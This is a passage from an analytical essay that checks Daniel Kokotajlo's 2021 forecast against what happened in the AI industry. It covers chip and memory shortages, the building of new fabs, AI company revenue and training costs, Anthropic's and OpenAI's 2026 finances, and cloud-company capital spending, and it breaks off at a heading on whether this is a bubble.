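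None of these shares is a "significant fraction" in the ordinary sense, and the shares for the 2022 and 2023 runs are closer to 1% than to 10%. Outside analysts estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra was exactly the size Kokotajlo forecast, but it used no Nvidia chips. Google trained it on its own processors, called TPUs, and shipped 2 million of them in 2023, according to CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* (2024).

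Kokotajlo's other numbers don't support the claim either. He imagined a run of 5×10^25 FLOP spread over a year, which would need only about 4,800 H100s at the speed Meta achieved. The run would have to be about 25 times as large to occupy a tenth of the 1.2 million H100s for a year.

The claim would have been more plausible if the chip industry had stayed at its 2021 size. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $10.6 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2022. A $240 million training run, the cost implied by Kokotajlo's assumptions for 2023, would have been about 2% of that, and a $900 million run more than 8%. He was fairly close on the size of the run but seems to have badly underestimated Nvidia's growth. Most of the additional chips went to other users and other kinds of work.

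### Two different shortages before 2025

The chip shortage under way when Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021 came mainly from the pandemic and had little to do with AI. Makers of cars and consumer electronics cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic because they expected a slump. When demand recovered, chipmakers had already given their capacity to other customers. Carmakers could not finish cars for lack of chips that cost a few dollars each, and the shortage cost the industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021.

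The general chip shortage ended earlier than *What 2026 looks like* predicted, partly because chipmakers built new fabs. Customers had also been ordering the same chips twice to be sure of getting enough, as CNAS explains, so real demand was lower than orders had suggested. Manufacturers were left with idle capacity and heavy losses, and by 2023 memory companies were losing money on their memory chips.

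An AI-specific shortage began in 2023, when Nvidia could not get enough CoWoS packaging capacity to turn the available wafers and memory into finished chips. TSMC expanded that capacity quickly. According to Morgan Stanley figures in Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, Nvidia's CoWoS allocation nearly quadrupled from 2023 to 2024 and was expected to reach eleven times its 2023 level by 2026.

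The evidence that this shortage eased in 2024 is less clear than Spicer's verdict suggests. Clara Collier told Kokotajlo in the Asterisk interview that the shortage had intensified, especially for HBM. But CNAS finds that electricity for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and that TSMC was using only about 70% of its capacity for 3-nanometre chips in early 2025. (The nanometre figures name generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) TSMC therefore had spare capacity to make wafers for its most advanced chips.

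The shortage probably did ease for logic wafers, while HBM and packaging stayed tight. AI companies could still get more wafers and memory by outbidding smartphone makers for existing capacity, and TSMC was adding packaging lines. New fabs were not the main reason supply improved. I think the prediction was wrong about the cause, and the evidence is mixed on whether it was right that the shortage would ease.

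### How many fabs opened, and why not more

Using a Wikipedia list, Spicer found seven new fabs that came online between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed capable of making chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. But Collier said in the interview that nearly all the new fabs were late and that she didn't think any had been in production in 2024.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona is a weak counterexample. TSMC told investors in January 2025 that the plant had begun high-volume production of 4-nanometre chips in the last quarter of 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process from the same generation, so the plant was relevant to AI. TSMC had announced it in May 2020 and started construction in 2021, before Kokotajlo wrote his forecast. But it produced chips for only the last few weeks or months of 2024, too late to affect supply that year. Counts of new fabs can also miss expansions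 of existing sites, such as the buildings in Tainan where TSMC started making 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022. Collier's statement is wrong if taken literally, but her broader point holds.

Chipmakers' caution contributed to the shortage, along with slow construction. TSMC and the large memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. Overbuilding had just hurt them, and memory companies have a long history of going bankrupt that way. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and has three now. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, still told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. In Kokotajlo's story, chipmakers respond to the excitement of 2022 and 2023 by building "lots of new fabs". In reality they waited, and didn't order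 the fabs in 2023 that could have helped relieve the shortage in 2026.

Kokotajlo conceded that he had overestimated how fast fabs would be built. Collier then raised a wider criticism, that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo said he used to believe this but now considered it a myth. He argued that fabs were only one of many physical things, and that he had not predicted widespread robots or self-driving cars.

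His reply is partly fair. The growth in packaging capacity shows that physical production can grow faster than experts forecast, and his pessimism about self-driving cars looks excessive now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. But fabs are the only physical industry whose expansion he described in any detail, and he got its timing wrong in the direction Collier had in mind, although one case is not enough to establish a general bias.

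### Export controls, tariffs and AI-assisted design

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Kokotajlo's forecast had put this in 2024. Astral Codex Ten lists the error among the exceptions to his good record. He seems to have been right that the conflict would hardly slow hardware progress, at least outside China.

The export controls mainly change who gets the chips. Nvidia's H200, an older AI chip, uses the same limited supply of TSMC wafers, HBM and packaging as its newest products. In March 2026, when uncertainty over the rules held up H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which American companies had already ordered. CNAS, which favours tight controls, argues from this that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies. That is true only while manufacturing capacity is the limit.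 When electricity was the limit, as in much of 2024 and 2025, American companies might not have had a powered data centre for a chip withheld from China.

Tariffs have had less visible effect on supply. The United States exempted semiconductors and servers from its broad "reciprocal" tariffs in April 2025, and none of the technology executives CNAS quotes on the shortage blames tariffs.

In the forecast, AI reduces the time and talent needed to design chips and makes it easier for new companies to enter the industry. Kokotajlo called this effect "small but growing". Google had already published a method for laying out the components of its TPUs with reinforcement learning in June 2021, though other researchers have disputed how much better it is than conventional software. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving algorithms, had found a way to simplify an arithmetic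 circuit in a future TPU. Both are real uses of AI in chip design, but neither shows how much faster hardware as a whole has improved. Collier thought Kokotajlo had overestimated the effect of AI on chip design, and Kokotajlo agreed.

Even a large gain in chip design would have done little for supply in 2026. Google, Amazon and Broadcom all have AI chip designs that compete with Nvidia's, but they depend on TSMC to make them. Google reportedly missed its 2026 production target because it had not secured enough manufacturing capacity. A faster design process helps a company get more computation from each wafer, but it doesn't increase the number of wafers TSMC can make.

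### The shortage of 2026

The 2026 chapter describes a new chip shortage arriving "just when the fabs thought they had caught up to demand". This closely matches what happened on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which went from about 70% use in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of that year. TSMC delayed maintenance to increase output. In November 2025, Wei said that demand for advanced chips was about three times what the company could supply.

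AI chips, and the processors and networking chips that go with them, take up just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026). That leaves much less smartphone capacity that could be switched to AI chips than there was two years earlier. Customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and they booked all the capacity of its planned fourth Arizona factory before construction began.

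Packaging is a smaller problem than it was in 2023, but sources disagree about how much smaller. SemiAnalysis, quoted by CNAS, called CoWoS capacity "tight but easing" in early 2026. In July, according to Bajarin, TSMC still described packaging as tight enough to limit its customers' growth. The August 2023 forecast said packaging was unlikely to remain a serious bottleneck after 2024. It underestimated supply by a factor of about three, but it underestimated demand by even more, so it still predicted too early an end to the shortage. Kokotajlo's expectation of relief in 2024 was therefore common, even among specialists with two more years of evidence.

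Memory shows the shortage most clearly. Worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% in a year, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The quantity of memory shipped rose by only about 4%. If both figures cover the same twelve months, the average price rose about 4.5-fold:

4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the kind of DRAM in current computers and servers, also rose, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter because revenue from ordinary DRAM grew even faster. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which do much of their work on servers with conventional processors and so need a lot of ordinary DRAM. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20% as their makers struggled to compete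 for memory.

Forecasters have struggled to keep up with the growth in memory revenue. One public model from 2024 put combined 2026 revenue from DRAM and NAND flash, the memory used for long-term storage, at $214 billion. By July 2026, Bajarin had raised the estimate to between $550 billion and $570 billion. Counterpoint's figures suggest that even this is too low. DRAM brought in $97 billion in the first quarter and nearly $200 billion in the third. If revenue did not fall in the second quarter and does not fall in the fourth, DRAM alone will bring in more than $590 billion for the year.

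Higher memory prices also mean that a dollar of data-centre spending buys less. The research firm TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory would make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total capex growing by 50% in 2027. These figures imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. TSMC's expansion makes such a fall unlikely, so the 68% is probably too high, but higher prices clearly account for a large part of the growth in spending.

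Renting chips has also become more expensive. Rental prices normally fall as better hardware arrives, but by spring 2026 an H100, a chip from the 2023 generation, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. The price of a newer B200 rose from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to more than $5 in mid-March. Kokotajlo gave no price of compute for 2026, so his forecast doesn't include any effect of the new shortage on prices.

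Some buyers may again be stockpiling in case of shortages. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that PC makers kept buying DRAM aggressively in late 2026 despite weak sales, because they expected supply to be tight in 2027. That resembles the double ordering of 2021. The rental market is better evidence that the shortage is real, since a company that rents a chip by the hour has little reason to hoard it.

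### When new supply arrives

Chipmakers are now building on the scale that the 2026 chapter describes. TSMC plans a record $60 billion to $64 billion in capital spending for 2026, up from a plan of at most $56 billion in January. In October it raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44% but left the spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected TSMC to spend about $75 billion in 2027.

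Wei told investors that month that the company had nearly 25 construction projects under way (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab and is installing equipment. It expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned but almost five years after it announced the fab in December 2022. An additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2028, a much shorter lead time, which shows how much lead times depend on the site.

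Memory prices were still rising at the end of 2026, though more slowly. TrendForce forecast fourth-quarter increases of 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM and 15% to 20% for NAND, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). It expected quarterly DRAM increases to shrink from 5–10% at the start of 2027 to 0–5% in the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The forecast does not show prices returning to their 2025 level.

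Industry sources quoted in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) were gloomier, expecting the leading manufacturers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. Such a fall in total output would be extraordinary with every fab running, so the estimate may refer to supply for buyers outside the server market, since manufacturers have been moving capacity away from them. Wei said in April that TSMC's supply would not meet demand until 2027. The memory companies expect a longer shortage, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said it could last until 2030.

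## AI company revenue and whether it repays training costs

AI companies pay for chips with money from customers or investors. In his chapter on 2023, Kokotajlo predicted that customer revenue would be high enough to repay the cost of training the largest models within a year or so. Spicer counted this among the most impressive predictions in the forecast, and Clara Collier also treated it as fulfilled in her interview with Kokotajlo. The prediction was correct as written, but a company can meet that standard and still lose money every year.

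### Gwern's estimate for GPT-3

In a footnote to *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo cites an estimate by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that GPT-3 was earning OpenAI about $120 million a year, or 20 times its training cost. He inferred from this one model that larger models would also earn back their training costs.

OpenAI's public figures give a similar number. In March 2021 the company announced that GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day for outside applications, or about 6 billion tokens. At the list price for the largest version, six cents per thousand tokens, that comes to $360,000 a day, or about $130 million a year.

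Actual revenue was probably much lower. Fortune reported in January 2023 that OpenAI expected less than $30 million in revenue from all its products in 2022. Many of the words counted in the 2021 figure may have come from smaller and much cheaper versions of GPT-3, or from customers using free credits.

Kokotajlo's inference holds after the correction, since $30 million in revenue is about five times what GPT-3 cost to train. But OpenAI still expected a net loss of about $545 million for 2022.

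### Which costs the revenue has to cover

Revenue can repay a training run only after the company has paid to serve the users who bring it in:

payback time in years = training cost ÷ (yearly revenue − yearly cost of serving users)

If Gwern's revenue figure is right and inference cost nothing, GPT-3 would have earned back its $6 million training cost in 18 days. If annual revenue was $30 million and half of it went to inference, it would have taken about five months.

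Like the forecast's claim, the formula leaves out staff, experiments and the next model. A company must start training that next model while it is still selling the current one, because customers move quickly to better models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Fast growth accounts for much of that share. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so an older model could have kept all its sales and still ended up with less than 30% of the total. Even so, a model that needed a full year to repay its cost would rely on sales from the second half of its life, when customers have alternatives.

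Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example in a 2025 interview of how a company can profit from every model and still lose money every year. The company spends $100 million on a model in the first year and earns $200 million from it in the second. It also spends $1 billion in the second year on a new model, which earns $2 billion in the third, and $10 billion in the third year on another. Each model earns twice what it cost, but the company loses $100 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third.

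The company's losses are harmless if each new model sells as well as the last, because the company then makes a large profit in the first year that it stops increasing its training budget. But if a $10 billion model fails to sell, the profits on all the earlier models fall far short of its cost.

### OpenAI in 2023

Collier based her verdict on OpenAI, which had roughly $2 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2023, with training costs above $100 million. Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a company growing this fast it is well above the year's actual revenue.

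The New York Times reported that OpenAI's monthly revenue reached $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700% since the start of 2023. This implies monthly revenue of about $17 million at the start of 2023, and Collier's figure implies about $170 million at the end of the year. Revenue for the year would total about $800 million if it grew by a constant percentage each month, or $1.1 billion if it grew by a constant amount. Actual 2023 revenue was probably about half of Collier's annualized figure.

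In January 2024, OpenAI spent most of its revenue on running its models for users. According to The Information, a technology news site, its compute margin, the share of revenue left after it runs its models for paying users, was 70% in October 2025, double the January 2024 level. At the earlier margin of about 35%, $1 billion in annual revenue would have left $350 million, enough to repay a $100 million training run in three to four months. A $300 million run, within the range Kokotajlo forecast, would have taken about ten months to repay, which fits the forecast of "a year or so".

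Once other costs are included, the result is a loss. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI had planned to spend about $800 million on training and data and about $500 million on staff in 2023, and that it spent considerably more than planned on training and data. Subtracting both planned amounts from the $350 million leaves a loss of about $950 million, before the cost of serving ChatGPT's many free users. These numbers are rough and come from leaks, but no plausible correction would turn the loss into a profit.

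Kokotajlo's claim was right about OpenAI, the market leader, but OpenAI was also unusual in 2023, and it isn't clear that the claim was right about any other company. Amodei has said that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $100 million at the end of that year. Google paid for its models from its advertising business, and Meta gave its models away.

### Anthropic's accounts in 2025 and 2026

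Until late 2026, most figures on AI developers' finances came from leaks. Then, on 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. A week later, it added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The table combines figures from *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including compute and staff. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and non-cash donations.

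| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating result ($ billion) | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | −2.1 | Negative |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | Loss | Negative |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | −1.7 | −13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | +1.0 | 19% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | 15% |

Compute is the largest cost. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered only about two-thirds of its compute bill, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the company had $11.6 billion of revenue against $5.6 billion of compute costs, or $2.08 for every dollar. Covering the compute bill is much harder than meeting Kokotajlo's test, because the bill includes far more than the final training runs. Revenue that quarter also covered all of Anthropic's other costs, making it the company's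 only profitable quarter out of seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

Anthropic blamed its return to an operating loss in the third quarter mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The short-term compute cost significantly more than capacity reserved for years. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The compute spending is harder to exclude because Anthropic needed the chips to serve its customers and had to rent them at short notice during a shortage.

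Cheaper new models and contractual discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue compared with the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% growth in the second.

The final training run now costs little compared with revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $184 million a day. A run just under 10^26 FLOP, the upper limit for most Claude models of 2026, would cost at most about $240 million at 2024 chip rental prices. If a third of revenue remained after paying for inference, Anthropic would earn that back in four days. Its biggest models may cost several times as much, and chip rental is more expensive now, but repayment would still take weeks at most. A company can now pass Kokotajlo's test many times over in a quarter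 and still report an operating loss.

### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

In its prospectus, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but that figure has very little to do with the cost of AI. The operating loss was only $693 million. Nolan traces $72.4 billion of the difference to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Anthropic has to report these convertible notes at their current value. When investors value its shares more highly, the notes also become more valuable, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss. If a lender pays $1 billion for notes and the shares they convert into are later worth $4 billion, Anthropic reports a $3 billion loss without paying out any money. Its other shareholders bear the real loss, because they will own a smaller part of the company when the lender converts the notes.

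The same effect accounts for most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss, which brought the nine-month total to $104 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the notes as effectively converted already and dismisses the loss.

Cash flow is a better guide to whether Anthropic still needs investors' money to pay its bills. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used about $10 billion since its founding. Tully gives a lower figure of $122 billion for cash and short-term investments, which would mean it had used $19 billion. Even that is about three months' revenue in late 2026.

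### OpenAI's losses and the two ways of counting revenue

OpenAI has had more users for longer, but its finances look worse. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

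That is little better than in the first half of 2025, when OpenAI had revenue of $4.3 billion and an operating loss of $7.8 billion, according to The Information. The loss included about $2.5 billion of pay in shares. Without that pay, OpenAI spent about $2.20 per dollar of revenue. This comparison assumes that the adjusted 2026 figure also leaves out share pay, as such figures usually do. Revenue and costs have both grown greatly and at nearly the same rate, much as in Amodei's example.

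OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI disputes that growth has paused and describes its revenue as "rapidly growing".

In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) explains that the higher figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts them, and the lower figure did not.

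Suppose a customer buys $100 of AI use through a cloud company, which keeps $20 and passes $80 to the developer. A developer that reports gross revenue counts $100 and lists the $20 as a cost, while one that reports net revenue counts $80. The profit is the same, but the gross method makes the company look bigger and its profit margin smaller. Under accounting rules, the method depends on who controls the product before the customer receives it, so two companies with different contracts can use different methods and both be reporting correctly.

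Collins (2026) notes in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic reports its sales through cloud marketplaces on a gross basis. This choice greatly affects its reported revenue, nearly half of which comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Futurum Group had warned in the summer, in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), that gross reporting raises Anthropic's headline figures relative to companies that report net.

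Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. That is about 16% more than the $70 billion OpenAI would have reported in September by the same method. The lead appears to be more than 60% when compared with OpenAI's $50 billion figure, which was calculated differently.

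Counting revenue gross rather than net matters less for payback, because it adds the partner's cut to both revenue and costs and leaves the same amount to repay a training run. But it can distort simple comparisons of revenue with training costs, like Gwern's and Collier's.

### The chatbot market and its users

Kokotajlo put the worldwide chatbot market at about $2 billion in 2021 and expected it to grow faster than the projected 30% a year. At 30%, it would have reached about $7.4 billion in 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue alone is about $50 billion, nearly seven times as much. Growing from $2 billion to $50 billion in a little over five years requires a rate of more than 80% a year.

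However, the 2021 market consisted largely of scripted customer-service bots, while much of the revenue in 2026 comes from programming and other work that AI agents do for businesses. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token rather than from subscriptions. Kokotajlo's claim was also about 2022, and there is little evidence for it in that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the company's revenue that year was under 2% of the 2021 market. Kokotajlo was right about where the market was heading, but language models had little effect on it in 2022.

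The 2021 forecast of hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026 was too low. ChatGPT passed 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI (2026) reported 1.2 billion users across all its products in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users by October 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, 2026).

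Kokotajlo told Collier in June that the number was "already billions". The company figures do not quite establish that, because many people use both ChatGPT and Gemini, Google counts monthly rather than weekly users, and one person can have several accounts. They do show that well over a billion people use a chatbot regularly, so the forecast of "hundreds of millions" was too low by a factor of at least two on most readings, and usage reached that level about two years early.

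Most of these users pay nothing. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $42 per weekly user, including what businesses pay for access to its models. Free users add to inference costs and bring in revenue only if they later subscribe, see advertisements or persuade an employer to buy. Even a correct forecast of a billion users would therefore have been little help in predicting whether revenue would repay training costs.

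### Commitments that depend on future revenue

The forecast's claim compares revenue with money already spent, but by late 2026 the larger question was whether revenue would cover what companies had promised to spend. At the end of September, Anthropic had purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The total had reached $900.9 billion by the time of the filing reported on 10 November. The September total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

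| Part of the $895.4 billion | Amount ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Due by the end of September 2027 | 69.8 | 70 |
| Due from October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7 | 116 |
| Due from 2031 to 2045 | 447.9 | 30 |

The yearly averages are based on the payment dates MarketWatch reports. The average after 2030 is low only because Anthropic has not yet signed most of the contracts it would need for that period.

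Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, argues that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. The table supports that. If Anthropic keeps earning $2.08 for each dollar it spends on compute, as it did in its best quarter, it would bring in about $240 billion a year while paying $116 billion for compute. That revenue would be three times its annualized revenue in October 2026. Revenue would have to rise by a little over 40% from that October level to cover the compute payments alone.

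Tripling is a reasonable target given Anthropic's recent growth, since its annualized revenue rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. But growth slowed in the third quarter, and Williams and Mowshowitz offer very different explanations. Williams raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its other products is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's models had temporarily fallen behind OpenAI's and expected growth to pick up again. Annualized revenue in October was about 19% above the average rate for the third quarter, which fits Mowshowitz's view somewhat better. However, a company growing this fast would normally end a quarter well above its average for that quarter anyway.

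Anthropic bears much of the risk if demand falls short of expectations. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, emphasizes that customers can leave at any time, while the company is committed to its compute contracts for years. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Tully counts $630 billion in seven large infrastructure deals, of which 70% ($441 billion) cannot be cancelled. Some of the rest is fairly flexible, including contracts with SpaceX that Collins notes Anthropic can end with 90 days' notice.

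Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That alone would more than cover everything due under the commitments by September 2027. So far, other companies have paid for most of the buildings and chips that Anthropic uses. Its own capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, less than a tenth of what it spent on compute in the second quarter.

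## Capital spending by the cloud companies and what the compute is used for

Most of the chips that Anthropic and OpenAI use belong to much larger companies. The hyperscalers Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capital spending in 2026. That would pay for about 3,000 training runs at $240 million each, the most that a run just under 10^26 FLOP would cost at 2024 rental prices. This capital spending total and Kokotajlo's much smaller figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars" measure different things.

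### Capex from 2020 to 2026

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40 | 22 | 21 | 16 | 99 | |
| 2021 | 61 | 25 | 27 | 19 | 132 | +33% |
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 28 | 32 | 155 | +18% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 41 | 28 | 154 | −1% |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 76 | 39 | 250 | +62% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 118 | 72 | 413 | +65% |
| 2026 (guidance) | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 | about +77% |

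The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' accounts, with Microsoft's quarters regrouped into calendar years because its fiscal year ends in June. Rounding explains small differences in the totals. The 2026 figures are the companies' October guidance to investors, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier.

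Total spending hardly changed in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Amazon had built too many warehouses during the pandemic and was cutting back, which offset a rise of nearly half at Microsoft. The large increases began in 2024. In October 2026 the companies were telling investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

Capex is a poor measure of AI spending because it covers everything a company builds or buys for long-term use. Amazon's total includes its warehouses and delivery network. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion (65%) of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, but AWS also buys equipment for ordinary websites and databases. The Microsoft and Meta totals include finance leases, under which a company pays for an asset in instalments and gets most of the benefits of owning it. Ordinary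 rent doesn't count as capex, so a data centre that Microsoft rents from a smaller company may count only towards that company's capex.

None of the four companies reports how much of its capex goes to AI, but the share can be estimated roughly. Excluding Amazon's shopping business, they spent about $183 billion in the third quarter, up from about $30 billion a quarter in 2022, just before the boom. If their other cloud and internet services still need about $30 billion a quarter, about $150 billion went to AI, or a little over 70% of total capex including Amazon's shopping business. The share would be higher if AI has replaced some of that older spending, so 70% to 80% is a reasonable range. That implies $510 billion to $580 billion of AI spending in 2026, including spending on the AI systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

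Worldwide capital spending on AI is larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that spending by all companies that buy AI chips or build data centres for them would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

Computing power has grown faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

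### How the companies pay for it

The four companies at first paid for the boom mainly with profits from older businesses such as advertising, shopping and office software. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, fell from $209 billion in the 12 months to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's 12-month figure fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

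Companies that spend more than they take in must use savings, borrow, or get someone else to build. In three weeks of autumn 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, Alphabet about $25 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Meta also owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its partners cover the other 80%, about $33 billion, and Meta will pay rent on the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Arrangements like this spread a large upfront payment over many years and keep much of the cost out of Meta's capex.

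Long-term commitments now exceed current spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. The total is more than five times its 2026 capex. Only part of this is future capex, because it also includes energy and parts for TPU systems that Google sells to other companies.

Some chip suppliers also finance their own customers. Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce TPUs, may provide Anthropic with up to $42 billion of financing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Google may provide $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI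 in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

Anthropic is also starting to take on more of the capital cost itself. Under its Anthropic Direct plan, partners will provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic will lease what it needs for five years at a total of $125.2 billion before interest. In some cases it will buy the chips too. Tully notes that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic's own capital spending, which was tiny in the first half of 2026, could grow quickly.

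### Capex as a yearly cost

A training run uses chips for a few months, but cloud companies buy chips to use for years. Comparing the cost of a training run with capital spending therefore requires depreciation, which converts the purchase price to a yearly cost. For example, a $60,000 server that lasts six years costs its owner $10,000 a year.

Alphabet said that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of 7 to 40 years. If all four companies have the same split, and the buildings last 20 years on average, the midpoint of their 2026 guidance becomes:

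yearly cost = (0.65 × $730 billion ÷ 6) + (0.35 × $730 billion ÷ 20) ≈ $92 billion

Capital spending of $730 billion adds about $92 billion a year to the companies' costs while the servers last, not counting electricity, staff and interest.

The result depends heavily on how long AI chips stay useful. If servers last four years instead of six, the yearly cost rises to about $131 billion. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the large technology companies were assuming unrealistically long lives and so overstating their profits. Amazon had already shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. But rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is some evidence against a four-year life while chips are scarce, but much weaker evidence about what old chips will be worth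 once the shortage ends.

### The argument that this is a bubble

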